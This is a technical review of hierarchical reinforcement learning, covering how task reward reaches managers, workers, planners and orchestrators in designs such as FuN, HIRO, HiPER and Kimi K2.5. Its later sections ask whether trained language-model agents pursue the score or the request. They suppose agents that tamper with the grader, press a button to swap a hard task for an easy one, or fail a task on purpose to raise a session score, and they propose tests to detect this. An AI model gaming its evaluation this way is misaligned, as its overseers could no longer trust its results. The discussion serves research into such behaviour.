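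When skills are learned in advance, the global objective is used only to train the controller that chooses among them. A new task needs a new controller but can reuse the same skills. The controller's choices can be consistent and far-sighted even though no skill was trained for the task, but they can't make up for a missing skill. The ant could complete its tour of five points only by combining curved walks, and a controller trained on the task reward had to put them in the right order.

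Option-critic trains every part on the same objective. This prevents the short-sighted choice that sent Dietterich's robot to the wrong door, but it also removes the main reason for the parts to remain separate. Something outside the task return, such as a penalty for switching options, has to keep the options from shrinking to single actions. Reward-respecting subtasks fall between option-critic and skills fixed in advance, since each option learns from the task reward plus a bonus of its own.

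## Neural managers and workers: how much of the task reward reaches each level

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced FuN, a neural agent that, unlike option-critic, keeps its levels distinct. FuN's worker receives the task reward plus a reward for following the manager's goals. Most later neural designs with a manager and a worker build on FuN or deliberately depart from it. They differ mainly in how much of the task reward the worker receives, and some also change the manager's reward.

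### A direction as a goal

FuN plays video games from the screen image. Its manager turns each image into a list of numbers describing the situation, then gives the worker a direction in which those numbers should change over the next ten steps. The worker chooses the individual moves. It earns a subgoal reward for how well the agent's recent changes match the manager's recent directions:

r_goal(t) = (1/c) × sum over i = 1 to c of cos( s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i} )

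Here s_t is the manager's description of the situation at step t, g_{t−i} is the direction it set i steps earlier, and c is 10. The cosine is 1 if the agent moved exactly in that direction, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way.

The manager learns from the task reward alone. Training compares the reward that followed a goal with the manager's estimate. If the reward was higher than estimated, training turns the manager's goal for that situation towards the direction the agent went, and if it was lower, away from it. In Dayan and Hinton's maze learner, by contrast, a manager updated its values only when the levels below had carried out its command. FuN's rule relies on the worker eventually learning to follow the manager's goals.

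The designers decided against training the whole network on the task reward and letting the worker's errors adjust the manager's goals, because the goals would then have been internal signals with no meaning of their own. A version trained that way, without the subgoal reward, scored much lower.

### The worker's two rewards

FuN's worker maximises the task reward plus α times the subgoal reward, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The paper calls this a "softer approach" than Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, but it abandons the principle, because the task reward always has a weight of 1 and the subgoal reward never has a higher weight.

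Suppose the manager's direction points directly away from a pellet worth 1, and consider only the next step. The worker earns α for following the direction. It earns 1 − α for taking the pellet, which is 1 for the pellet minus α for moving the opposite way. The worker therefore takes the pellet if α is below 0.5. Under strict reward hiding, it would follow the manager's direction whatever the pellet was worth.

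In the games tested, giving the worker some task reward helped. A version whose worker earned only the subgoal reward did better than the other altered versions but worse than the full agent. Scores rose with the weight α in *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but the best α could be lower in other games.

The full FuN agent did well where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it got through the first room in fewer than 200 million observations and then explored several more rooms, while an agent without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million to get through the first. Two of FuN's learned goals corresponded roughly to a ladder and a key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals for the same room. These results come from the five best of 100 runs with different settings.

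### One reward, two discount factors

FuN's levels can also discount later rewards at different rates. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the discount factor was 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. In the other Atari games it was 0.95 for the worker and either 0.95 or 0.99 for the manager.

Levels with different discount factors can disagree even about the same task rewards. Suppose the agent can have 1 unit after 10 steps or 2 units after 40:

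| Discount factor | 1 unit after 10 steps | 2 units after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

The worker prefers the first and the manager prefers the second. The preference changes at a discount factor of about 0.977, where a 30-step delay halves a reward's value. Each level is consistent by its own standard, but the objective "maximise the task reward" doesn't determine which is right.

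The subgoal reward can outweigh the worker's preference for the smaller reward. Suppose the smaller reward lies at right angles to the manager's direction, so that heading for it loses the worker a subgoal reward of 1 on each of ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, those ten rewards are worth about 7.6, while the worker's preference for the smaller reward is worth only 0.34. Any α above about 0.05 would therefore make the worker follow the manager's direction.

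A far-sighted manager doesn't always help. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, FuN did best when the manager's discount factor was 0.99. In *Frostbite*, it did best at 0.95, scoring about seven times as high as the other agents. In *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, the best agent had no hierarchy and a discount factor of 0.95.

### Learning from out-of-date orders

In any feudal design where both levels learn at once, including FuN, the manager's old experience goes out of date as the worker improves. FuN avoids this problem by learning only from fresh experience, so it needs a lot of data.

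Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent called HIRO that can reuse old experience. It controls a simulated four-legged "ant". At regular intervals, the manager orders a change in the position of the ant's body and limbs, and the worker's reward is minus the distance between the target and the position it reaches:

r_goal = −‖ s_t + g_t − s_{t+1} ‖

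In HIRO, the worker receives no task reward, which is a return to reward hiding. The manager receives all the task reward that arrives while a goal it has set is active.

Suppose that early in training the manager ordered three metres east and the worker managed only one. The stored record now links the order "three metres east" with a result that the improved worker would no longer produce. HIRO keeps the recorded movements and reward but replaces the order with one that would lead the current worker to make those movements, probably something close to "one metre east". It tries ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the candidate g with the smallest value of:

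sum over recorded steps i of ‖ a_i − worker(s_i, g_i) ‖²

Here a_i is the recorded action, worker(s_i, g_i) is the action the current worker would take in the same state, and g_i is what remains of the candidate order at that step.

A simpler alternative, hindsight relabelling, treats whatever state the agent reached as the goal the manager had set. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared it with HIRO's method in a U-shaped ant maze, averaging over at least five runs. Both methods made learning faster than no relabelling, and HIRO's worked better.

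Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on three navigation tasks. In Ant Maze, the ant has to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target, and the ant jams the block in the way if it walks straight ahead. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. The table gives success rates for HIRO, for versions of it with features copied from FuN, and for an agent that learned varied skills before the task.

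| Agent | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With FuN's training rule for the manager | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With FuN's directional reward | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With FuN's learned goals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With all three FuN features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skills learned in advance | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

FuN's worker receives the task reward, but this feature was not among those copied, so the comparison doesn't show whether hiding that reward from the worker helps. Nachum and colleagues attribute much of HIRO's success to using raw positions as goals, which gives the worker a useful reward from the start. Their attempts to adapt option-critic also failed, and they suggest that a simulated ant can hardly learn to walk from the task reward alone.

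In Ant Push, the manager contributes the choice of route. The task reward increases as the ant approaches the target, so walking straight ahead increases it at first. To succeed, the manager has to choose a detour that brings less task reward for a while. The worker is rewarded for reaching each position the manager sets, whichever route the manager chooses.

### What the hierarchy adds

An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks, which might suggest that long plans need a manager and a worker. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested that idea in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target.

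The first experiment varied how long HIRO kept each order. The manager needed to learn from stretches of more than one step, but making them longer still didn't clearly help further. Keeping orders for longer while gathering experience helped more, though not enough to explain HIRO's lead.

They then trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy alongside HIRO. It learned from a mix of 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. When its value estimates also used the rewards from three steps at a time instead of one, the shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO, though slightly worse in Ant Maze. Most of HIRO's advantage therefore seemed to come from the experience it gathered.

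Two other agents gathered good experience without a manager. Explore & Exploit alternates between a policy trained on the task reward, which is in control 80% of the time, and a policy trained to reach random goals. Switching Ensemble alternates at random between five policies, all trained on the task reward. Each agent matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push.

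In Explore & Exploit, the goals are random and only take the ant to new places, while a single policy trained on the task reward learns the whole route. HIRO's success is therefore weak evidence that long plans depend on local goals. It is also no evidence that an agent can succeed without a global objective, since every successful agent in the study had at least one policy trained on the task reward. Nachum and colleagues caution that they examined few designs and tasks and didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks. Using separate networks for separate policies consistently helped, even in the agents without a manager.

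Hierarchies also help agents that never explore, so exploration can't be the whole explanation. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) studied agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings. In a large ant maze, a hierarchical agent called HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, while a comparable agent without a hierarchy succeeded 16% of the time.

One reason is that discounting makes it hard to compare actions when the goal is far away. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Wasting a step lowers the value by about 0.009 if the goal is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.00007 if it is 500 steps away, which small errors in the estimates can easily hide. A nearby subgoal makes the difference large enough to detect. Zhou and Kao trained a policy without a hierarchy using estimates based on subgoals, and its success rate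 rose to 55%. They attribute the remaining gap to the recordings, which contain many good actions for reaching nearby places but few for reaching any particular distant one.

Their own method, SAW, first trains a policy to reach nearby subgoals. It then trains a second policy to take similar actions when given only the final goal, with more weight on subgoals that lead towards it. Across 20 sets of recordings, SAW matched or beat the best existing methods, including HIQL, and it was the only method to achieve more than trivial success with a simulated humanoid in a giant maze. Subgoals helped in training, but the finished agent has no manager and pursues one goal throughout each run.

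### A manager that avoids uncertain orders

HIRO's manager receives exactly the task reward. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) adds a penalty for giving orders with unpredictable results. For example, a worker may be able to squeeze through a narrow doorway but reach a nearby junction more reliably, so the manager should favour the junction. A separate network learns to predict where the worker will end up after each order, and the penalty is proportional to the spread of those predictions.

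The manager's extra reward is the change in this penalty from one order to the next. An uncertain order lowers the manager's reward immediately, and the next order restores the same amount. Over a whole run the changes cancel, except for the terms at the start and end, so Srivastava and Jerath conclude that the best policy stays the same.

In their algorithm, however, the cancellation may be incomplete. The manager's value estimates depend on the present state and the new order but not on the previous order, so training may fail to credit the refund to the order that caused the penalty. If some of the penalty remains, the manager can receive different rewards for two runs with identical outcomes because it gave different orders. Its objective then wouldn't be strictly context-invariant, much like that of option-critic with a switching cost. Srivastava and Jerath also keep the extra term small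 relative to the task reward.

They compared their agent with HIRO and with HRAC, which limits the manager to subgoals the worker can reach within a set number of steps. After five million steps, their agent succeeded on Ant Fall in 37% of attempts, against 6% for HIRO and none for HRAC. On Ant Push, the rates were 19%, 13% and 18% in the same order, which are too close to separate with five training runs each. On Ant Maze, they were 83%, 79% and 83%. Predictable subgoals seem to help most when a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping the block in the wrong place in the chasm. HIRO reached 66% on Ant Fall in its original test, which allowed twice as much training and counted the best policy found, so some of the new agent's advantage may come from faster learning.

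### Rewarding workers for what comes next

The workers in Marzi and colleagues' HiMPo, the system tested in the foraging game, earn the manager's advantage. This gives them no direct share of the environment's reward, but the advantage contains that reward along with the manager's estimate of what will follow:

advantage = r + γ V(next state) − V(present state)

V(next state) is the manager's version of an exit value. Suppose V(current state) is 10 and γ is close to 1. An agent can eat food, which earns a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 8, or deliver it, which earns nothing now but prolongs the game and leads to a state worth 12.

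| Choice | Environment's reward | Advantage | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 3 | 3 + 8 − 10 = 1 | 4 |
| Deliver | 0 | 0 + 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |

The advantage alone favours delivering over eating, but adding the environment's reward counts the food twice and makes eating look better. This could explain why adding that reward lowered returns so sharply in the hardest version of the game. Workers that earned only the environment's reward did no better in that version, with an average return of 375.

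In another test, robots earned rewards for visiting new parts of an area. With seven robots, HiMPo scored 121. It scored 117 both when workers also earned the environment's reward and when they earned only that reward, so hiding it from workers made little difference.

This version had a middle level of sub-managers, each of which received part of the manager's advantage plus the task reward collected by the worker it was directing. When sub-managers did not receive the worker's reward, the score fell to 67. A sub-manager gives several orders under each of the manager's goals, and its share of the manager's advantage is the same for all those orders, so it needs the workers' rewards to distinguish good orders from bad ones.

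HiMPo's proof of alignment assumes that only one level changes at a time. In practice all the levels learn together, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the trained system.

### Giving the worker the final goal

A designer can also let the worker take the final goal into account without changing its reward. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use a single network that generates one or more subgoals, starting with the most distant, and then an action. The final goal remains an input at every stage, so the network can still use it to generate the next subgoal or the action if an early subgoal is poor.

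The network learns from recordings by copying what they contain, with more weight on the parts that made progress. One value function, V, measures progress for both subgoals and actions:

weight of a subgoal = exp( β [ V(subgoal, final goal) − V(present state, final goal) ] )

weight of an action = exp( β [ V(next state, nearest subgoal) − V(present state, nearest subgoal) ] )

Here V(x, y) estimates how good it is to be in state x when trying to reach y, and β sets how strongly progress counts. Training scores subgoals by progress towards the final goal. It scores actions only by progress towards the nearest subgoal, even though the part that chooses them has access to the final goal.

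The table gives success rates in per cent for this design, HIQL (whose worker receives only the subgoal), and a policy without a hierarchy.

| Task | Chain-of-Goals | HIQL | No hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a giant maze | 78 | 65 | 0 |
| Moving one cube | 97 | 41 | 99 |
| Moving two cubes | 54 | 2 | 23 |
| Moving three cubes | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Unlocking, opening and placing objects | 78 | 38 | 51 |

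Choi and colleagues argue that HIQL does badly with cubes because its worker lacks information about the final goal. The policy without a hierarchy receives the final goal and almost always succeeds with one cube, which supports their argument. Two of their other results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. When they replaced their network with a Transformer, a more common type, success with one cube fell from 97% to 19% although the final goal was still an input. When the agents received camera images instead of exact positions, HIQL moved one cube successfully 99% of the time, even though its worker did not receive the final goal.

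The chain of subgoals also explains little of the gain in the cube tasks, because the network generated only one subgoal there, and generating more made the results worse. In the giant maze, two subgoals worked best, and the ant almost never reached the goal without any. The designer still has to choose the number and spacing of subgoals for each task.

The final goal stays the same throughout a run but can change between runs. A designer can send the trained ant to another corner of the maze by changing one input, without retraining it.

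### Which level adapts

When the two rewards conflict in HIRO, only the manager has an incentive to change its behavior, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze. If the manager directs the ant straight into the block in Ant Push, the worker still earns its full reward for reaching the position the manager set.

Adapting only the manager isn't always enough. Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO's worker on random goals for two million steps, then froze it while the manager learned. Performance on the harder navigation tasks got worse because different stages required different movements, which the worker could no longer learn. On a simpler task, gathering apples and avoiding bombs, the frozen worker did better than the standard one.

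In FuN, both levels can adapt. A worker that leaves the direction the manager set to collect a nearby reward loses some subgoal reward, and the designer's choice of α determines whether the detour still increases the worker's total reward. If the detour earns more task reward than the manager predicted, the manager's training rule moves its future goals towards the direction the worker took. HiMPo instead prevents much of the conflict between the levels by deriving the worker's reward from the manager's estimates, so the worker's reward changes whenever those estimates do.

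Once training stops, a worker like HIRO's will keep following a bad order until the next one arrives, so the interval between orders limits the damage. Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals from 5 to 100 steps in Ant Maze and found that 10 worked best and that learning became unstable at 50 or more. In Ant Push, their manager repeatedly redirected the ant around the block, and the ant followed a smooth arc to the target.

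## Language-model planners and executors: a new objective in every prompt

Like the Chain-of-Goals ant, an agent built on a language model receives its final goal as an input, in this case a written request that can specify almost any goal.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model agent to divide its decisions between a planner, which proposes subgoals, and an executor, which carries out each subgoal over several steps. The same language model does both jobs. At every turn, it receives the request, its recent observations and its current subgoal. It then writes KEEP or SWITCH, the subgoal to follow, and an action, in that order. After KEEP, it has to copy the old subgoal word for word. For example, an agent asked to clean a cup and put it in the cabinet might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for six turns and then switch to "clean the cup".

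### How HiPER assigns credit

Nobody supplies the subgoals or checks whether the agent has reached them, and there is no subgoal reward. The environment gives a reward of 10 for completing the task. Training spreads the credit for it using two value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return while it follows subgoal o. Leaving out the way the method also averages over later turns, the training signals are:

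for an action: r + γ V_next − V_low(s, o)

for a subgoal: R + γ^k V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

for keeping or switching: (q − β) × [ V_high(s) − V_low(s, o) ]

R is the discounted reward over the k turns the subgoal lasts, and s′ is the state where the next subgoal begins. V_next is V_low for the next state, except on a subgoal's last turn, when it is V_high. In the last formula, q is 1 if the agent switched subgoals and 0 if it kept the current one, and β is the probability the agent assigned to switching.

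Using V_high on the last turn gives the executor an exit value. Suppose the agent can finish "find a cup" by picking up a cup beside the sink, which leads to a state worth 8, or one in the bedroom, which leads to a state worth 6. A reward for finding a cup would be the same for either cup. HiPER's executor gets about 2 more for the cup beside the sink, so it has a reason to avoid the kind of mistake Dietterich's robot made when it went through the wrong door.

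The switching signal is based on the same comparison as option-critic's termination rule. If choosing a new subgoal is worth 7, continuing is worth 5 and β is 0.4, the signal is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for switching and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 for keeping the current subgoal. Switching therefore becomes more likely and keeping less likely.

The training signals for the planner and the executor therefore both depend on the task reward. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the value estimates are exact and training uses full returns, these signals on average push the network towards a higher task return. Under similar assumptions, the executor's signal is also no noisier than it would be without the hierarchy.

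### What produced the gains

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They trained two small open language models, the 7-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B |
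|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 19.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| PPO | 82.8 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 75.5 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 52.1 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 67.4 |
| HiPER | 97.4 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 71.4 |

None of the other methods has a hierarchy. PPO uses learned value estimates, RLOO and GRPO compare whole attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same state. HiPER led by a large margin on tasks with several dependent parts. When the 7B HiPER agent had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GiGPO.

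Some of HiPER's advantage comes from having the model write down a subgoal. When the other methods used HiPER's prompt with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, PPO rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO from 86.7% to 91.1%, but GRPO fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. The prompt alone closes about half the gap between GiGPO and HiPER.

The two-level training signals seem to account for the other half only when HiPER also applies a penalty. It deducts this penalty on every turn that the agent keeps its subgoal, to stop it from adopting one subgoal for the whole run. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty. The 1.5B agent reached 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3 but only 76.6% with no penalty. The lower score is below PPO with the same prompt, although PPO's results varied by several points between runs.

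The penalty also complicates the claim that every level is trained to maximize the task reward. An agent that keeps its subgoal on 20 turns of a successful run loses 6 of its 10 points, ignoring discounting. Two runs with the same actions and the same result can earn different totals because one agent renamed its subgoal more often. HiPER's combined objective is therefore not strictly context-invariant, and neither is that of option-critic with a switching cost.

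### Borrowed subgoals

HiPER's planner learns its subgoals from the task reward. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) instead gets its subgoals from a language model, which it queries only once. Its agent plays TextCraft, a text version of crafting in *Minecraft*. The agent receives a target item and a list of recipes, and earns a reward only for making the item.

The language model received 50 recorded games and wrote two programs. One splits any recording into subgoals, and the other checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal. For a game that ended with a birch trapdoor, the subgoals were one log, six planks and one trapdoor.

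Two small policies, an employee and a manager, learned from the results. The employee copied the recorded actions and then trained on reaching subgoals in a learned model of the game. It got credit for the final item only when that item was its subgoal. The manager copied the recorded sequences of subgoals and then trained in a model that contained the trained employee. When the manager proposed a subgoal, the model ran the employee, and if the employee failed within the step limit, the state did not change. The manager got credit only for games that ended with the target item, so it learned to propose subgoals that this employee could reach.

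That adjustment mattered more than the quality of the plan. The full system made the target item in 56% of games. An employee that followed a fixed list of achievable subgoals, taken from successful games, made it in 24%, slightly worse than the 28% for an agent with no subgoals. Small failures compound along a fixed list. If a game requires five subgoals and the employee reaches each with a probability of 90%, it finishes 59% of the time. At 95%, it finishes 77% of the time.

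SCOPE's imperfect subgoals lowered its success rate only slightly, since replacing them with subgoals that the researchers designed by hand raised it to just 58%. An earlier system that consulted GPT-3.5 throughout each game succeeded 52% of the time and took 164 seconds per game, compared with 3 seconds for SCOPE.

Lu and colleagues also tested misleading subgoals by replacing item names in the subgoals with the names of other items, using the same replacements in training and testing. When they replaced a quarter of the names, the employee reached 29% of its subgoals and the system made the target item in only 9% of games. When they replaced all the names, the system made the target item in 2% of games.

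The manager's own objective was correct throughout, since its credit still depended on the real target item. Like Root in Dietterich's maze, it had the right goal but bad options. It probably also had little chance to recover, because it trains only on successful games and there were few.

### Training only the orchestrator

SCOPE's manager learns to direct an employee that no longer changes. In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) at Moonshot AI did something similar on a far larger scale. An orchestrator breaks a request into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. The sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, much like skills fixed before the controller's training, except that they take written instructions. The team trains only the orchestrator, treating the sub-agents' reports as observations, because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which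 sub-agents did well.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

r_perf scores the answer y to the request x. The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself. Alone, this term would encourage the orchestrator to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Both λ weights fall to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

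Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone and 50% of the time when it first tries splitting the work. If the two extra terms add 0.1 each, splitting earns 0.7 and working alone earns 0.6, so the orchestrator practises splitting. If practice raises its success to 75%, splitting remains the better choice after the extra terms have gone. If success stays at 50%, the orchestrator has a reason to go back to working alone. (HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal is a constant, so it is still part of the objective at the end.)

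The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while a single agent scored 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage may come from spreading a long search over several memories. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, though the published details aren't enough to reproduce it.

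Freezing the sub-agents also keeps them from adapting to the orchestrator. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared the alternatives on BrowseComp, starting each from the same model, which scored 72.5%. Training only the main agent lowered the score to 70.4%, and training the sub-agents too, with one shared team reward, gave 71.0%. Their own method scored 73.5%. It uses a judge with access to the correct answer to label each sub-agent's report, so that helpful reports aren't penalized when the team fails and harmful ones aren't rewarded when it succeeds. A one-point gain over the starting model is weak evidence against freezing, especially as Moonshot used a different model and training process. The efficiency gain was clearer, with the longest chain of steps per question falling from 403 to 244.

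The frozen part can also be the top level. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search sub-agent that earns a reward only when a frozen main model answers correctly from the documents it found. In *s³* (2026), the agents have no leader or assigned roles, and each receives the same team reward. Together, the trained agents did better than the best of an equal number of separate attempts. A whole system can therefore train on one global objective without a top-level controller.

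### Where the objective comes from

In HiPER, SCOPE and K2.5, each request sets the objective, which then stays fixed for the run. If the request is for a clean cup in the cabinet, the run is judged by that result, whether the current subgoal is to find the cup or to wash it. The next request may be for a hot apple, with no retraining in between.

HiPER's training objective, leaving aside its penalties, is an average over requests:

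J = average over requests x of [ expected task reward for x ]

Since the agent reads the request before it acts, it never has to give up success on one request to gain success on another. Suppose half the requests are for a hot cup and half for a cold one. An agent that heats the cup when asked to heat it and cools it when asked to cool it gets the highest possible score on both. In general, if the network is large enough, the best policy for the average is the best policy for each request taken separately. (A small network may do worse on some requests in order to do better on others, but training makes that trade. The agent never faces it.)

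This makes it hard to infer the agent's goal from its training. An agent that pursues the highest total score over all requests and an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives would behave identically on every training task.

### One objective, or a procedure for many?

"Score well on whatever is asked" can be read as a context-invariant objective only if the request counts as part of the outcome. A single function, r(x, y), scores every answer to every request, whatever the active subgoal. But the request is also a command in force, and a hot cup ranks above a cold one under one request and below it under another. Counting the order as part of the outcome likewise made "reach the bakery when the order is the bakery" pass as one objective for the courier's driver.

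In a more substantial version, the agent's objective is the score itself, however it is obtained. This objective ranks outcomes the same way under every request. It also predicts behaviour that no request calls for, such as tampering with the grader.

Alternatively, the score may be only a property of training, like Hubinger and colleagues' base objective, and training may produce a procedure that takes in a goal and pursues it. A satnav works like this. Its makers may have tuned it over millions of trips to get drivers to their destinations quickly, but it doesn't replace a distant destination with a nearby one to improve its average. The agent could still have a real goal during a run, and even search for ways to reach it, without having one that carries over to the next run.

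The second reading fits the training set-up more naturally, because nothing in training requires a preference between requests. But it isn't quite complete. HiPER's penalty presumably made the agent more likely to change subgoals, even though this wasn't part of any request. A trained system can have habits that persist across tasks without having a persistent goal.

### Evidence that would separate them

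To tell the two readings apart, we have to give the agent a choice where doing what was asked and getting a good score require different actions. High success rates don't distinguish the readings, since both predict them.

One such test would let the agent change the request it was given. HiPER's 7B agent completed every simple pick-and-place task, but only 84.8% of tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. Suppose an ALFWorld room contained a button that replaced the lamp task with a simple pick-and-place task. An agent pursuing the score would press it, because that would raise its chance of success by about 15 percentage points. An agent pursuing the goal it was given would not, because pressing the button would not get the object examined.

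Another test would put several requests in one session, with the first set up so that failing it makes the next three easy. An agent maximizing its total score across the session would fail the first request on purpose. Training on separate episodes leaves out such trade-offs between requests.

A researcher could also vary the scoring rule, roughly as *PARL* (2025) did when it tested a language model on blackjack. The model's average reward was 0.2 when its prompt included a record of earlier play with the true rewards, −0.12 when the record showed random rewards, and −0.09 with no record. Rewards shown in a prompt can therefore affect how a model plays. This doesn't show that reward was the model's objective, because its task was to win and an accurate record also shows which moves win.

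For HiPER, the test would vary the rule about subgoals. The agent would learn that keeping a subgoal now earned points, and the test would measure whether it switched less often on tasks where switching didn't affect the result. The agent would have to learn this from something other than the request, perhaps a note in the simulated room, because it could reasonably treat anything in the request as part of its task. If it switched as often as before, that would suggest a habit left over from training. It would also suggest a habit if K2.5's orchestrator still created sub-agents for jobs it could finish sooner alone, long after the reward for creating them had ended.

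If the agent ignores the button, it may not have learned what the button does, so the researchers should first check that it can use the button when asked to. They would also have to leave the tempting choice out of training, because the reward would otherwise teach the agent to take it and the test would no longer distinguish the two interpretations.

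## Context agents: a hierarchical planner without one utility function

A language-model agent can get a new goal with every request, but a context agent, as Charlie Steiner describes it in *Hierarchical planning*, gives itself several new goals before each movement. The design is theoretical, but it is probably the best argument that an agent can plan far ahead without a single ranking of outcomes.

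Steiner starts with a trip to buy groceries. People make a rough plan and fill in the details when they need them. They don't plan in advance for every shelf the peanut butter might be on, or decide how hard to tense every muscle. Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*. Their volunteers planned journeys hierarchically, which takes less effort when a plan lists lines and changes of line instead of every station.

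### How one goal opens another

Steiner calls a small model of the world a "context". It contains a few states, the actions available in each, and a forecast of where each action leads. The goal is specified separately by a reward function, which can depend on the action and the states before and after it. An agent can therefore use the same map of the town to look for vegetables or batteries. A context together with its reward function is what other designs call the active subtask.

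An abstract action has two jobs. Inside a rough plan, "go to the store" is a forecast that the agent will move from "at home" to "at the store". Once the agent chooses it, it becomes the goal of a more detailed plan:

(c′, R′) = T(c, a)

Here c is the current context, a is the chosen action, and T is the transition rule, which gives a new context c′ and a new reward R′. The full definition also includes a starting context, a starting reward, and lists of real-world actions and possible observations.

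To decide on a movement, the agent works through these steps:

1. It begins with the starting context and the starting reward.
2. It infers which of the context's states it is in from everything it has done and observed.
3. It finds a policy that earns the most reward in that context and takes the policy's first action.
4. If that action is abstract, T supplies a new context and reward, and the agent goes back to step 2. If it is a real movement, the agent makes it, records what it observes and goes back to step 1.

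Suppose an agent starts with a reward for having groceries. Its rough plan is to cycle to the store, buy vegetables and tofu, and come home, so its first action is "go to the store". This action opens a context in which the agent plans to put on shoes and a coat and fetch the bicycle. "Put on shoes" opens another context, and at some lower level the agent tenses a muscle.

The bicycle light dies on the way to the store. The agent still starts from groceries and chooses "go to the store", which leads to a context for riding the bicycle. There it infers that the light is out and chooses "buy some batteries", which leads back to "go to the store", now with a reward for getting batteries. In most hierarchies, plans only become more specific as they go down, but Steiner lets a context lead back to the context that led to it.

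An agent built this way could keep planning forever and never act, so Steiner requires that it eventually reach a real action with probability 1. One way to ensure this is to include a context that contains only real actions and that the agent can always reach. If each round of planning had a 10% chance of reaching that context, the chance of still planning after 50 rounds would be about 0.5%. An agent with no randomness in its planning could get stuck permanently, so Steiner suggests adding some noise.

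### A fixed reward at the start of every plan

After every movement, the agent returns to step 1. It drops the whole chain of goals, then plans again from the same starting context and reward, much as Dietterich's greedy taxi started again from Root. This return matters most for whether the agent has a global objective, because it means every movement begins with a plan to maximise the same fixed reward at the top.

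Starting again also keeps the lower goals up to date, because a context agent can't keep an outdated subgoal for more than one movement. *Ensuring Reasoning Consistency in Hierarchical Architectures* describes agents that may behave irrationally because their lower levels fail to respond when something changes higher up.

The drawback is that the agent can't carry a useful reward from one context to another either. The reward for batteries came from the context for riding the bicycle. Inside the shop, the plan for groceries leads straight to the vegetables and no longer passes through that context. Unless some context it uses in the shop also tracks the dead bicycle light, the agent will go home without batteries.

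The starting reward also doesn't fully determine how the agent behaves. Having groceries earns the same reward whether the agent bought them or robbed a neighbour. The agent goes shopping because the transition rule leads from "get some groceries" to a context about shops, which contains no action for robbery. With a different transition rule, the agent could steal the groceries for the same starting reward. Steiner says that optimisation can be "hidden" from the starting context in what the transition rule has learned and in the detail that lower contexts add to a vague instruction. For example, "Go over there" doesn't specify walking on two legs.

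Root's reward didn't determine the behaviour of Dietterich's robot either, but taking the wrong door was a mistake under that reward, whereas robbing the neighbour is not a mistake under the starting reward.

This is also why Steiner says such an agent has no utility function over states of the universe. Each reward ranks only the states of one context. The agent has no rule for converting a point of "groceries" reward into points of "batteries" reward, and no context contains the whole world.

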